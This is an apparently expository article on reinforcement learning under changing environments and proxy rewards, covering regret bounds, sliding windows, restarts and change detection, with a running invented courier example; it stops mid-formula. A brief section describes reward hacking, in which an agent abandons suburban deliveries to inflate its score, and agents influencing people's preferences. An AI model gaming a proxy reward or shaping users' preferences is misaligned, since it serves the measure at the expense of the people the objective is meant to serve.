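# Reinforcement learning in changing environments and the risks of a moving objective

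## Background: reinforcement learning, changing environments and proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well, without anyone showing it the right action. The field grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics of optimal control, and engineers have since used its methods to play video games, place advertisements and train language models.

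Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules and that the reward measures what people want. Both assumptions tend to fail in deployed systems. The failures also interact, because an agent that adapts quickly to a changing environment can adapt just as quickly to a flaw in its reward.

In a hypothetical example, a delivery firm uses an agent to assign couriers to deliveries, and the agent's reward is the number of deliveries completed per hour. Traffic and demand change while the agent is running, and so does what customers want.

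### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For the invented courier agent, the state consists of the couriers' locations, the waiting orders and the time, and an action assigns couriers to orders.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) defines as (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

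The last item, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent maximises the expected return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. The discount factor also implies a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the invented courier agent decides once an hour with γ = 0.9, it looks about ten hours ahead, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on those ten hours resembling the ones it learned from.

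Many methods work through a value function, Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Given accurate values for the best policy, choosing is easy, since the agent just takes the action with the highest Q. Q-learning, the classic way of estimating those values, corrects one entry in a table after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

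The bracket is the difference between the new estimate from the latest step and the table's current value, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the table. In the invented example, suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the table's value for sending one courier to the station district is 38. In the next hour the courier makes 5 deliveries and ends up in a state whose best action has a value of 40. The new estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41, which is 3 more than the current value, so the entry rises by 0.1 × 3 to 38.3.

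A table is impractical when the states are images or city maps. The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 replaced the table with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from the screen. DQN also stores past transitions in a replay buffer and samples them repeatedly for training.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. They run the policy, calculate the return, and make actions more probable if they led to a better return than expected and less probable otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far each update can move the policy.

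An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value collects no evidence about the others. It has to divide its time between exploitation, taking the action that looks best, and exploration, trying other actions to improve its estimates. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. Random actions usually earn less reward, so designers often reduce ε towards zero during training. This is sensible in a fixed environment, where the agent has less left to learn over time.

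### What the guarantees assume

For the table version of Q-learning there is a proof. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy. Policy-gradient methods, Murphy notes, provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. (Q-learning with a neural network can diverge even in a fixed world, so the proof never covered DQN.)

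All of this assumes that P and R stay fixed. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Q-learning, deep Q-learning, the original policy-gradient algorithm and actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function together, as products of research on stationary environments. It treats changing dynamics as a fundamental limitation for them. A non-stationary MDP has the same five components, but P and R are indexed by time, as Pₜ and Rₜ. The best policy can then change from one moment to the next, so theorists in this setting measure dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to a comparator that uses the best policy for each moment.

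Some convergence results still hold when the environment changes. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that Q-learning converges to a fixed table of values when the environment switches between modes, provided that the learning rate meets the usual conditions and every combination of state, action and mode occurs infinitely often. The last condition is demanding. It suits a city that alternates between rush hour and quiet evenings, because both keep recurring, but not one that builds a bypass, because that change is permanent.

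Outside such special cases, a condition that the proof relies on becomes a drawback. Suppose the invented courier agent has spent 1,000 hours on one route, averaging 4 deliveries an hour, and roadworks then cut this to 2. A second route would give 3. This example ignores future rewards, so the estimate is just an average. If the agent weights all its hours equally, which means a learning rate of 1/n after n hours and satisfies the proof, it needs another 1,000 hours on the bad route before its estimate falls to 3. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops below 3 after 7 hours, but it never settles, because random good and bad hours keep changing it.

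Estimates also go stale because the agent updates only the values of the actions it takes, and a better learning rate doesn't fix this. States it no longer visits keep their old values or, if a neural network estimates the values, may be assigned almost any value. Störck and colleagues trained DQN on a standard test problem in which a car must climb a hill, and made the engine lose power over time. Based on the learned values, they judge that overestimation is a particular problem in changing environments.

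Stored data can also mislead an agent. Methods like DQN need less new data because they reuse old experience, but after a change the replay buffer is full of transitions from the old environment. Störck and colleagues compared several methods on six drifting problems, with ten runs of each. PPO, which trains only on data just collected by its current policy, had the highest average return on three of the six. Fresh data were not always enough, though. PPO never learned a task in which the agent picks one of two boxes and the rewards flip at set times, and its return fell sharply on a pendulum-balancing task.

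Old experience can still be useful after an environment changes. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and that adapt only through the history in their input. More history usually provides more evidence in a stationary task. They point out that in a changing task, the same history can become stale or misleading, then useful again when an earlier regime returns. For example, an agent that deletes last winter's data in June may need them again in December.

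The third thing to break is exploration, which has often stopped by the time the environment changes. DQN failed to adapt in the same six-problem comparison, and Störck and colleagues think the likely reason is an exploration schedule that wasn't designed for drift. Without exploration, an agent can still detect that a favoured route has got worse, because it keeps using that route, but it can't detect that a neglected one has improved. Suppose the invented courier agent chooses among ten districts once an hour, and ε has shrunk to 0.01. It then tries any particular neglected district by chance about once in 1,000 decisions, or once in six weeks of round-the-clock work, and never if ε falls to 0.

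### The reward as a stand-in

The second assumption, that the reward measures what people want, is weaker than it looks, even in a world that never changes. The reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in the field, is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals. Even if it is true, someone still has to find the right signal.

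The true objective is what the designers or the people affected actually want. In practice, designers reward something measurable in its place, called the proxy reward. The invented delivery firm wants orders to arrive on time and intact, in every part of the city, without couriers jumping red lights, but its agent's reward counts deliveries per hour. If a trip in the centre takes 10 minutes and a trip to the suburbs takes 30, a courier who alternates between them makes 3 deliveries an hour. One who never leaves the centre makes 6, for as long as central orders last, so the agent can double its reward by abandoning the suburbs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective.

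The same problem arises in two ways of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code, and gives a reward when the check succeeds. Both signals are proxies. The reward model can be wrong about what people like, people can like a bad answer, and tests can pass code that whoever wrote the tests would not want to use.

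### What can move, and what moves it

"The world changed" can mean that the environment, the true objective or the proxy reward changed. Each can change because of outside events, the designers' actions or the agent's own behaviour. The table shows the nine combinations for the invented courier agent.

| | Outside events | The designers | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Roadworks close a bridge | The firm buys electric bikes | Couriers crowd the central pick-up points and slow each other down |
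| True objective | Customers start to care more about a reliable time slot than about speed | The firm decides that couriers' safety matters as much as speed | Months of very fast delivery teach customers to see 40 minutes as a failure |
| Proxy reward | A phone update changes when the app logs an arrival | The firm adds a penalty for late orders | The firm switches to customer ratings, and the agent's choice of whom to serve decides who gets to rate |

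These changes need different repairs. A stored transition records a state, an action, a reward and a next state. When the bridge closes, the recorded next states are wrong, and the agent needs new experience. When the firm adds a penalty for lateness, only the recorded rewards are out of date, and the firm can recompute them if it logged the arrival times. When customers come to prefer reliability, nothing in the record looks wrong. Deliveries per hour hold steady, the learning curve looks healthy, and the agent keeps optimizing for something people have stopped wanting. No method that adapts to the reward signal can correct this, because the signal hasn't changed, so somebody has to ask the customers what they want.

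The sources of change need separating for a similar reason. Outside events don't depend on the agent's actions, so a designer can try to detect or forecast them. Designers know when they make changes themselves, and can give the learning algorithm that information. Changes that the agent causes are harder to handle because a new policy produces a new pattern of change. Störck and colleagues describe factory transport lines whose carts wear at different rates, depending on how heavily the plant uses each one. If a learned policy selects which cart runs, it also affects how quickly each cart wears, and therefore how its environment changes.

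An ordinary MDP has a single, fixed reward function, so it cannot represent an agent that influences its own objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends it to a dynamic-reward MDP, which has a separate reward function for each set of preferences a person might come to hold. The same event can then score well by the preferences someone has today and badly by those they will have next year, and the agent's actions can affect which preferences those are. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings. The invented firm would face a mild case of this if it replaced deliveries per hour with customer satisfaction, because the agent could raise satisfaction either by delivering faster or by getting customers used to waiting.

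## Establishing what changes, how fast, and how much loss is unavoidable

Before choosing a method, a designer who suspects that an environment is changing needs to find out what kind of change it is and how much reward even a good agent will lose. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the diagnosis into four questions: what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it can know the new value. The paper sorts eleven earlier models of changing environments by their answers to these questions. In some models, the agent immediately learns that something has changed and exactly what the new value is, while in others it learns neither. A guarantee for one of these models may therefore not hold for a system that fits another.

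The word "non-stationary" also has a stricter meaning in probability theory. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a process is strictly stationary only if shifting all the observation times by the same amount leaves the joint probabilities of the observations unchanged. An MDP with fixed rules can fail that test. If the invented couriers all start the day at the depot and then spread out, the distribution of their locations changes every hour, although P and R stay the same. A trend in the log is therefore weak evidence that the environment has changed. Comparing early and late outcomes of the same action in the same state is more useful.

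### The kinds of change

Which old records an agent can still use depends on whether the rewards or the transitions changed, as the lateness penalty and the closed bridge showed. A designer can often tell the two apart in a log. For a given state and action, a change in R shifts the average reward, while a change in P shifts how often each next state follows.

How an agent should use its past data depends on the timing of the change. After an abrupt change, the agent can trust data from after the change point but should doubt anything earlier, so it needs to find that point quickly. Under gradual drift, no single point separates old data from new, and the newest data are the best available but already slightly out of date. For recurring conditions, Run and Ding recommend memory that the agent can retrieve by regime, but such memory is useless after a one-way change.

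What an agent knows about a change matters as much as the timing. Keplinger and colleagues illustrate this with a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a frozen lake and moves in the intended direction only with some probability. The ice then becomes more slippery. An agent that knows the new probability can plan a new route if it has time. If it knows only that the ice has changed, it can rely less on its old data but must still learn the new probability. Without any notice, it must infer the change from its own slips. For the invented courier agent, these cases correspond to a published road closure with a diversion time, a bare warning of "disruption", and a run of unexplained late deliveries.

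Some changes leave no trace in the data that an agent collects. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant under a policy if the policy's data have the same probability distribution with or without the change. For example, a robot that never uses one of its joints gets no evidence that the joint has weakened, however much data it collects. The fault matters only when a later task needs that joint. Their method uses test movements before the next task is known to estimate how much strength remains, and computes a cautious lower estimate of the return for each possible task. If that estimate is too low for a task, the robot uses a safe fallback policy. The method assumes that at most one component has changed, which is a strong assumption for an ageing machine.

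### Testing logged data for change

Most designers start with a log rather than a chance to experiment. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a statistical test for this situation. They first separate several things that might stay constant over time:

- the transitions and rewards themselves
- the Q-function of every fixed policy
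- the Q-function of the best policy
- the best policy
- the policy that collected the data

Each of the first three implies the next, so if the transitions and rewards stay constant, the best policy does too. The policy that collected the data can change even when the environment doesn't. For example, a firm can change its dispatching rules while the city stays the same.

The test checks whether the Q-function of the best policy is constant, because testing the transitions directly is hard when a state has many dimensions, and testing every possible policy is impractical. A small drawback is that the test could report a change even when the best policy stays the same. For example, the Q-values would double if every delivery suddenly earned twice the reward.

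The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a candidate change point u, and estimate the Q-function twice, once from the data before u and once from the data after it. Li and colleagues use fitted Q-iteration, which applies the Q-learning update to a whole dataset through repeated regression.
2. Measure the gap between the two estimates, either as an average over the logged states and actions or as the largest gap anywhere.
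3. Multiply the gap by √((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀), where T₀ and T are the start and end of the data. This weight shrinks towards the ends, where one of the two estimates rests on little data. Keep the largest weighted gap over all candidates.
4. Simulate how large that number would be from noise alone, and report a change if the real one is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

To find the latest change, the designer runs the test on longer and longer stretches of data ending at the present, stops when it first detects a change, and then trains on the longest stretch in which it found none. In simulations with 25 subjects, the test kept false alarms near the intended rate but worked less well on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

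Li and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app sent activity suggestions to doctors in their first year of training. Each week for 26 weeks, the app sent each intern a suggestion with probability 1/4. The state included recent steps, sleep and mood, and the reward was the average step count. Interns might get used to the messages or tire of them, so that a helpful prompt became a nuisance. The team learned policies from the first 22 weeks of data and used the last four to estimate what each policy would have achieved.

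The results differed by specialty. Among 141 interns in emergency medicine, the test detected at least one change, and a policy based only on data from after the change gained about 130 to 170 steps a day over one based on all the data. Among 125 interns in family practice, it detected no change. Among 211 interns in paediatrics, it detected at least two changes, but discarding the older data lost about 40 to 110 steps a day. This is probably because conditions after the later change resembled those before the earlier one, so the discarded data were still informative. Discarding old data after a correctly detected change can therefore make a policy worse if earlier conditions have returned. The differences are also small, at most about 2% of roughly 8,000 steps, and they are estimated from logged data because nobody used the new policies to send messages.

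The app randomised its messages, so the study's data, unlike many logs, covered both actions throughout. A log from the invented courier agent, which sends nearly everyone to the districts it rates highest, would contain little evidence about the other districts, and no test can recover a dormant change from it.

### Measuring the loss

Knowing that an environment changes does not tell a designer how much the change will cost. The simplest model for working that out is the bandit problem, which has actions but no states: at each step the agent picks one of K actions and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Let μₜ(a) be the expected reward of action a at step t, μₜ* the highest expected reward at that step, and aₜ the agent's choice. Dynamic regret over T steps is

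Regret(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [ μₜ* − μₜ(aₜ) ]

In an MDP, the same sum uses expected returns instead of single rewards. Both versions measure lost proxy reward, so an agent with no dynamic regret may still serve its customers poorly.

Older work often compared the agent with the single best action in hindsight. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that this action can earn less than choosing the best action in each round, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose the courier agent handles 1,000,000 orders, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. For the first half, each order earns 0.8 in the centre and 0.4 in the suburbs; then the two swap. Either fixed choice earns 600,000 in total. An agent that never leaves the centre therefore has zero regret against the best fixed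 choice, yet it earns 200,000 less than the 800,000 it could have earned by moving to the suburbs at the swap.

The amount of change needs a measure too. Besbes and colleagues use the variation budget V, an upper limit on the total movement of the expected rewards:

Σₜ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ maxₐ | μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a) | ≤ V

Only the largest change at each step counts toward the budget. A single change in an action's reward from 0 to 1 uses up a budget of 1, and so do changes of 0.01 at each of a hundred steps. The swap in the courier example used 0.4. For MDPs, Run and Ding add the changes in P to the changes in R, while *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* keeps a separate budget for each.

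### How the loss grows with the change

A simple strategy gives the standard rate by splitting the T steps into blocks of length H and restarting the agent's learning in each block. The agent then loses reward in two ways.

The loss from learning comes from noise in the rewards. An agent needs roughly 1/ε² trials to tell apart two actions whose rewards differ by ε, so within a block of H steps it cannot reliably separate actions that differ by less than about 1/√H. Choosing the worse action for the whole block loses up to H × 1/√H = √H in reward. Over T/H blocks, the total loss is up to T/√H, which shrinks as the blocks get longer.

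The cost of drift comes from acting on old estimates. If the rewards move by a total of v within one block, the agent's choice can be wrong by an amount of order v for up to H steps, which costs about H·v. Adding up the blocks gives H·V, because the movements within all the blocks together cannot exceed V. Longer blocks increase this cost. Ignoring constant factors,

Loss ≈ T/√H + H·V

The two terms are equal when H³ᐟ² = T/V, so the best block length is about (T/V)^(2/3). Setting the derivative to zero gives the same length up to a constant factor. Each term is then V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so the loss grows at that rate. The table applies the formula to the invented courier agent with T = 1,000,000. Its last two rows show what happens if the designer picks the block length for the wrong amount of change.

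| V | H | Learning cost | Drift cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,150 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,000 (4%) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 (20%) |
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 (10%) |
| 1,000 | 2,150 | 21,500 | 2,150,000 | No guarantee |

A hundred times as much change raises the loss less than fivefold if the block length is chosen to suit it. Overestimating the change wastes effort on relearning, but underestimating it is worse, because the bound on the loss then exceeds the total reward available and guarantees nothing.

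In practice V is rarely known in advance. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) shows that choosing the amount of memory from T alone gives a loss of order (V + 1)·T^(2/3). This bound is useless once V reaches T^(1/3), which is 100 in the courier case. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (Wang, 2022) derives the full rate without knowing V, for smooth problems with a single peak. But the proof takes its regret bound from an earlier framework, MASTER, and Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report in *DARLING* that they found an error in MASTER's analysis and could not repair it.

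### Why no method can do better in the worst case

Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can beat the block strategy's rate, although the strategy looks crude. For every policy, some environment within the budget causes a loss of at least a constant times (K·V)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Their proof constructs the difficult environment, also dividing time into blocks of length H. In each block, one action drawn at random has an average reward of 1/2 + ε, and all the others average 1/2. With ε ≈ 1/√H, the block ends before any policy can reliably identify the good action, so the policy loses about √H. The next block has a new draw, and nothing learned from the last one helps. Each draw uses up ε of the budget, for a total of about (T/H)·ε. To keep this total within V, H must be at least about (T/V)^(2/3). At that minimum length, the loss over all T/H blocks, again about T/√H, is about V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

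For the courier case with V = 10, this means about 464 reshuffles, each worth roughly 0.02 per order. No single reshuffle would look alarming on a chart. The loss comes from differences that are slightly too small to detect before they change.

The same argument extends beyond separate actions. Cheung and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d^(2/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for linear bandits, in which d features determine the reward of every action. For MDPs, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound and a nearly matching algorithm, whose loss also grows as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), multiplied by the cube root of the number of state-action pairs. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that several simple algorithms reach the bandit rate, including periodic resets and sliding windows, which the next section describes.

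Dividing the rate by T gives the loss per step, (V/T)^(1/3). If V stays fixed while T grows, the loss per step falls towards zero and the agent eventually does almost as well as the comparator. If V grows in proportion to T, the loss per step stays constant, and in the worst case no method can bring it down to zero. Learning can still be worthwhile, since the agent may earn most of the reward, but more experience of the same kind will not remove the remaining loss.

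Because the loss per order grows with the cube root of the change per order, the invented firm would need an eighth as much change per order to halve its loss. It cannot slow the changes in the city, but it could get the same effect by pooling eight times as many orders over the same period, if they all carried information about the same conditions.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated a restarting algorithm with two actions whose rewards rose and fell in waves, averaging over 20,000 runs per setting. With a fixed budget, the loss grew roughly as T^0.70, compared with T^0.67 in theory. When the budget grew as T^0.5, the exponent was 0.92, compared with 0.83 in theory, and when it grew as T^0.9, the loss was nearly proportional to T. Over horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 steps, drift increased this algorithm's loss somewhat more than the formula predicts.

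A few large changes are much easier to handle than many small ones with the same total. Suppose the courier agent's budget of 10 consisted of ten complete reversals, which leave eleven stable stretches. The loss from learning in each stretch is about the square root of its length, for a total of √(11 × 1,000,000) ≈ 3,300, compared with 43,000 for the worst kind of drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound for MDPs with abrupt changes: the loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the product of the number of changes and the number of episodes. They stress that neither abrupt change nor drift is a special case of the other. A slow drift has a small V but changes at every step, so a formula that counts changes is useless for it. A designer should estimate both the number of changes and their total size.

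### What the bound leaves out

Both the bandit and the linear proofs rely on changes that the past cannot predict. Many real changes are predictable, and Cheung and colleagues note that an agent could learn the pattern first if the changes followed a stable random process. Suppose the courier firm handles 1,000 orders a day, and the start and end of rush hour each move the rewards by 0.3. Over 1,000 days this uses a budget of 600, for which the formula gives a loss of about 170,000, or 17%. Adding the time of day to the state removes all of that variation. (A later section covers forecasting in general.)

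The standard rate also assumes noisy rewards. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, gives noise a budget of its own, Q, which limits the sum over all steps of the largest reward variance among the actions. Up to a logarithmic factor, the smallest worst-case loss is the lesser of T and

K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) · min(V, √V)

The four terms are the losses from trying each action once, estimating fixed rewards, tracking drift through noise, and checking neglected actions. When noise is at its maximum, the third term grows at the familiar rate. With no noise, the second and third terms vanish, but the loss from checking remains because a neglected action can still improve unnoticed. For ten districts, V = 10 and a million orders, that loss is about 10,000, or 1%.

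In a noise-free problem, an agent that knows the budget V can try every action once and permanently drop any that scored more than 2V below the best, since those actions can never catch up. An agent that doesn't know V can't safely drop any action. Zhang proves that, in the worst case, a single policy for all budgets loses on the order of (T/K)^(1/4) times as much as a policy that knows its budget. For ten districts, that factor is about 18.

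Dynamic regret is a total, so it does not show when the losses occur. It can be the same for an agent that loses 4% of its reward evenly over time and one that fails completely for a few weeks. Run and Ding therefore suggest also reporting recovery time, the number of steps after a change until the agent's average performance returns to a chosen fraction of the best possible.

Finally, exploration can do more harm than the theory allows for. In the theory, a failed trial loses at most one unit of reward, and the agent can try any action at any moment. In a real delivery business, a courier sent to test a dangerous junction might be injured, and a customer who received a late test delivery might never order again. An agent in an MDP also has to reach a state before it can test anything there, and Gerogiannis and colleagues assume that it can when they prove their guarantees. Nguyen and Huynh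 come closer to practice by including the loss from test interactions in the regret they try to minimise. Where such tests are harmful or forbidden, the unavoidable loss can be well above what the bandit formula gives.

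## Discarding outdated experience: windows, restarts and change detection

The most direct way to handle outdated experience is to stop using it. Gerogiannis and colleagues divide these methods into adaptive ones, which continually give old data less weight, and restarting ones, which occasionally erase what the agent has learned. Each group has two main methods.

| Method | How it forgets | What the designer must know | Running cost | Change it suits |
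|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Uses only the latest W records | Roughly how fast conditions drift, to choose W | Storing W records | Steady drift |
| Discounting | Shrinks the weight of every old record at each step | The same, to choose the rate | One running average per estimate | Steady drift |
| Scheduled restart | Clears everything at fixed intervals | The variation budget, to choose the interval | Relearning after every restart, needed or not | Drift, or changes on known dates |
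| Restart on an alarm | Clears everything when a test signals a change | What normal results look like or, for some tests, only a tolerable rate of false alarms | Running the test and trying neglected actions to supply it with data | Rare, abrupt changes |

### Windows and discounting

In bandit problems, designers usually combine a sliding window with an upper confidence bound (UCB). The agent averages each action's rewards within the window, adds a margin that is larger for actions with fewer recent trials, and takes the action with the highest total. Besides discarding old data, the window renews exploration, because as a neglected action's trials drop out of it, the action's margin grows until the agent tries it again.

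Choosing the window length W involves the same trade-off between noise and drift as choosing a block length. Suppose the invented courier firm tracks its on-time rate, which starts near 0.9 and falls by 0.0002 with every delivery. The average over a window has a random error of about 0.3/√W and lags behind the current rate by about 0.0002 × W/2. With W = 100, the random error is 0.03 and the lag is 0.01. With W = 900, the random error falls to 0.01 but the lag rises to 0.09, which would hide much of a serious decline.

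At each step, discounting multiplies the weight of every old record by λ, a number slightly below 1. (This λ is unrelated to the discount factor γ.) A constant learning rate α does the same with λ = 1 − α. For a steady drift, discounting with λ = 0.99 has the same noise and lag as a window of 199 records. But 199 steps after an abrupt change, the window contains no data from before the change, while the discounted average still gives that data about 13.5% of the weight.

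### Why windows are harder to use in an MDP

In a bandit, pooling data from a period when rewards changed does limited harm, because the average is off, apart from noise, by no more than the reward has changed. In an MDP, the agent also has to plan routes between states, and a wrong transition probability can make a short route look extremely long.

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) constructs an example with two states and two actions. In an invented courier version, a bridge and a tunnel connect the north and south of a city. Exactly one is open at any time, and a courier who tries the closed one ends up back where they started. The window covers 100 attempts.

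| Attempts | Open route | Where the courier is, and what they try | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Tunnel | North, bridge | 0 |
| 26 | Bridge | North, bridge | 1 |
| 27–50 | Bridge | South, tunnel | 0 |
| 51–75 | Tunnel | South, bridge | 0 |
| 76 | Bridge | South, bridge | 1 |
| 77–100 | Bridge | North, tunnel | 0 |

Every record is accurate, but in the pooled data the bridge worked once in 26 attempts in each direction and the tunnel never worked. A planner that relies on these averages estimates that a crossing takes 26 attempts, although a single attempt by the open route would have succeeded at any time. It may well stop trying to reach the other half of the city.

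The diameter of an MDP is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for that journey. The true diameter here is always 1, but Cheung and colleagues prove that the diameter estimated from the window grows in proportion to W. The usual allowance for statistical error doesn't solve the problem, because even the most favourable model within that allowance has a diameter of at least the order of √(W/log W).

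Their remedy, confidence widening, makes the agent more optimistic about transitions than the statistics justify:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the last W steps.
2. Put a margin around each estimate that shrinks as the number of observations grows. Add a fixed extra amount η to the margins for the transition probabilities.
3. Among all models within the margins, find the one with the highest possible long-run average reward, and follow the best policy for it.
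4. Plan again when the step count reaches a multiple of W, or when some state-action pair has come up as often since the last plan as in the whole window before it.

The margin limits the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so an η of 0.3 lets the planner move 0.15 of probability from "turned back" to "crossed". Even without the statistical margin, this raises the bridge's chance of success in the example from 0.04 to 0.19 and cuts the expected number of attempts to cross from 26 to about 5, which gives the courier a reason to keep trying.

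The proof uses the variation budget to limit how often the widened margins fail. If the current transition probabilities lie within the margins when a plan starts, the planner can choose a model with short journeys between states. If they lie outside, they must have moved by more than η within the window, which the budget allows only a limited number of times. A larger η makes such failures rarer but reduces reward at every step, because the agent plans with an overly optimistic model. Cheung and colleagues balance the two effects with η = √((Vₚ + 1)W/T), where Vₚ is the variation budget for transitions.

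With S states, A actions, a largest diameter of D and a total budget of V, the loss over T steps is of order D·(V + 1)^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4). For ten states, ten actions, a budget of 10 and a million steps, this is about 850,000 × D, ignoring constants and logarithms. The most the agent could earn is 1,000,000, so at this scale the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bridge and tunnel example is more useful to a designer than the bound, because it shows the danger of planning from a model that averages over several different worlds.

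Setting W and η also requires knowing the budgets. When they are unknown, Cheung and colleagues run a bandit algorithm on top of the learning algorithm to choose W and η. It divides time into blocks, picks a pair of values for each block, and judges the pair by the block's total reward. The bound stays the same up to logarithmic factors.

### Restarting on a schedule

Mao and colleagues avoid the pooled model by not building a model at all. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is a form of Q-learning for tasks that come in episodes of H steps, and it works as follows:

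1. Divide the episodes into equal epochs. At the start of each epoch, erase all counts and set every Q-value to the highest return that is possible from that step onwards.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest Q-value.
3. When a state-action pair has collected enough new visits, compute its average reward plus the average value of the states that followed. Add a bonus that shrinks with more visits, and a second bonus for the drift expected within the epoch.
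4. Replace the Q-value with this number if it is lower. Within an epoch, Q-values can only fall.

Every action's estimated value starts at the highest possible value, so the agent tries each action until experience lowers its estimate. The drift bonus keeps the estimates above the true values while the environment changes. In a later version, Mao and colleagues removed the need to know how much of the budget falls within each epoch.

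The number of epochs is (SA)^(−1/3)·V^(2/3)·H^(−2/3)·T^(1/3), which follows the same logic as the best block length for a bandit. For the invented courier agent, with ten states, ten actions, ten decisions per shift, a budget of 10 and a million decisions, the formula gives about 22 epochs of about 4,600 shifts each. At 1,000 orders a day, the agent would start learning again from nothing every six or seven weeks.

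RestartQ-UCB stores only a table, so it needs little computation. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, it earned rewards competitive with those of a leading rival algorithm while using 0.18% of that algorithm's computing time. A variant called Double-Restart Q-UCB learns the budget while running, but this adds a loss of order T^(3/4).

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, identifies two sources of waste in this design. Each restart erases everything, including what is still true, and restarts happen on schedule even when the policy works well. The paper tests three changes:

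- A partial restart raises each Q-value only by the most that the true value could have moved, given the budget, and not all the way to the maximum.
- An adaptive restart happens only when the agent expects to gain from it. The agent records its total reward over a window while it was learning, its best window so far and its current window. Suppose these are 40, 100 and 60. With n windows left, continuing should earn 60n, and restarting should earn 40 + 100(n − 1). Restarting is better if more than one and a half windows remain.
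- A selective restart adjusts only the Q-values on the path that led to a surprising result.

The two test environments were a small random MDP and a "combination lock" in which a wrong choice leads to a dead end and the large reward lies at the end of one of two long paths. Partial and adaptive restarts together cut RestartQ-UCB's dynamic regret by 74% in the random MDP and by 45% in the lock with abrupt changes. Selective restarts, combined with a different base learner, cut it by 91% in that lock.

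These gains are large, but they come from two small environments with five runs each. Partial restarts also need the budgets, and a cautious overestimate makes them almost the same as full restarts. Selective restarts began to fall behind after thousands of episodes. Adaptive restarts respond only to the agent's own reward, so they miss any change that doesn't lower it, such as an improvement in a district the agent rarely visits.

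### Restarting on an alarm

An alarm replaces the schedule with a statistical test. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls until they amount to something. Suppose the invented firm normally delivers 90% of orders on time and wants to know when that rate has dropped to 70%. After each delivery, it updates a statistic G:

G ← max(0, G + 0.9 − x − 0.1)

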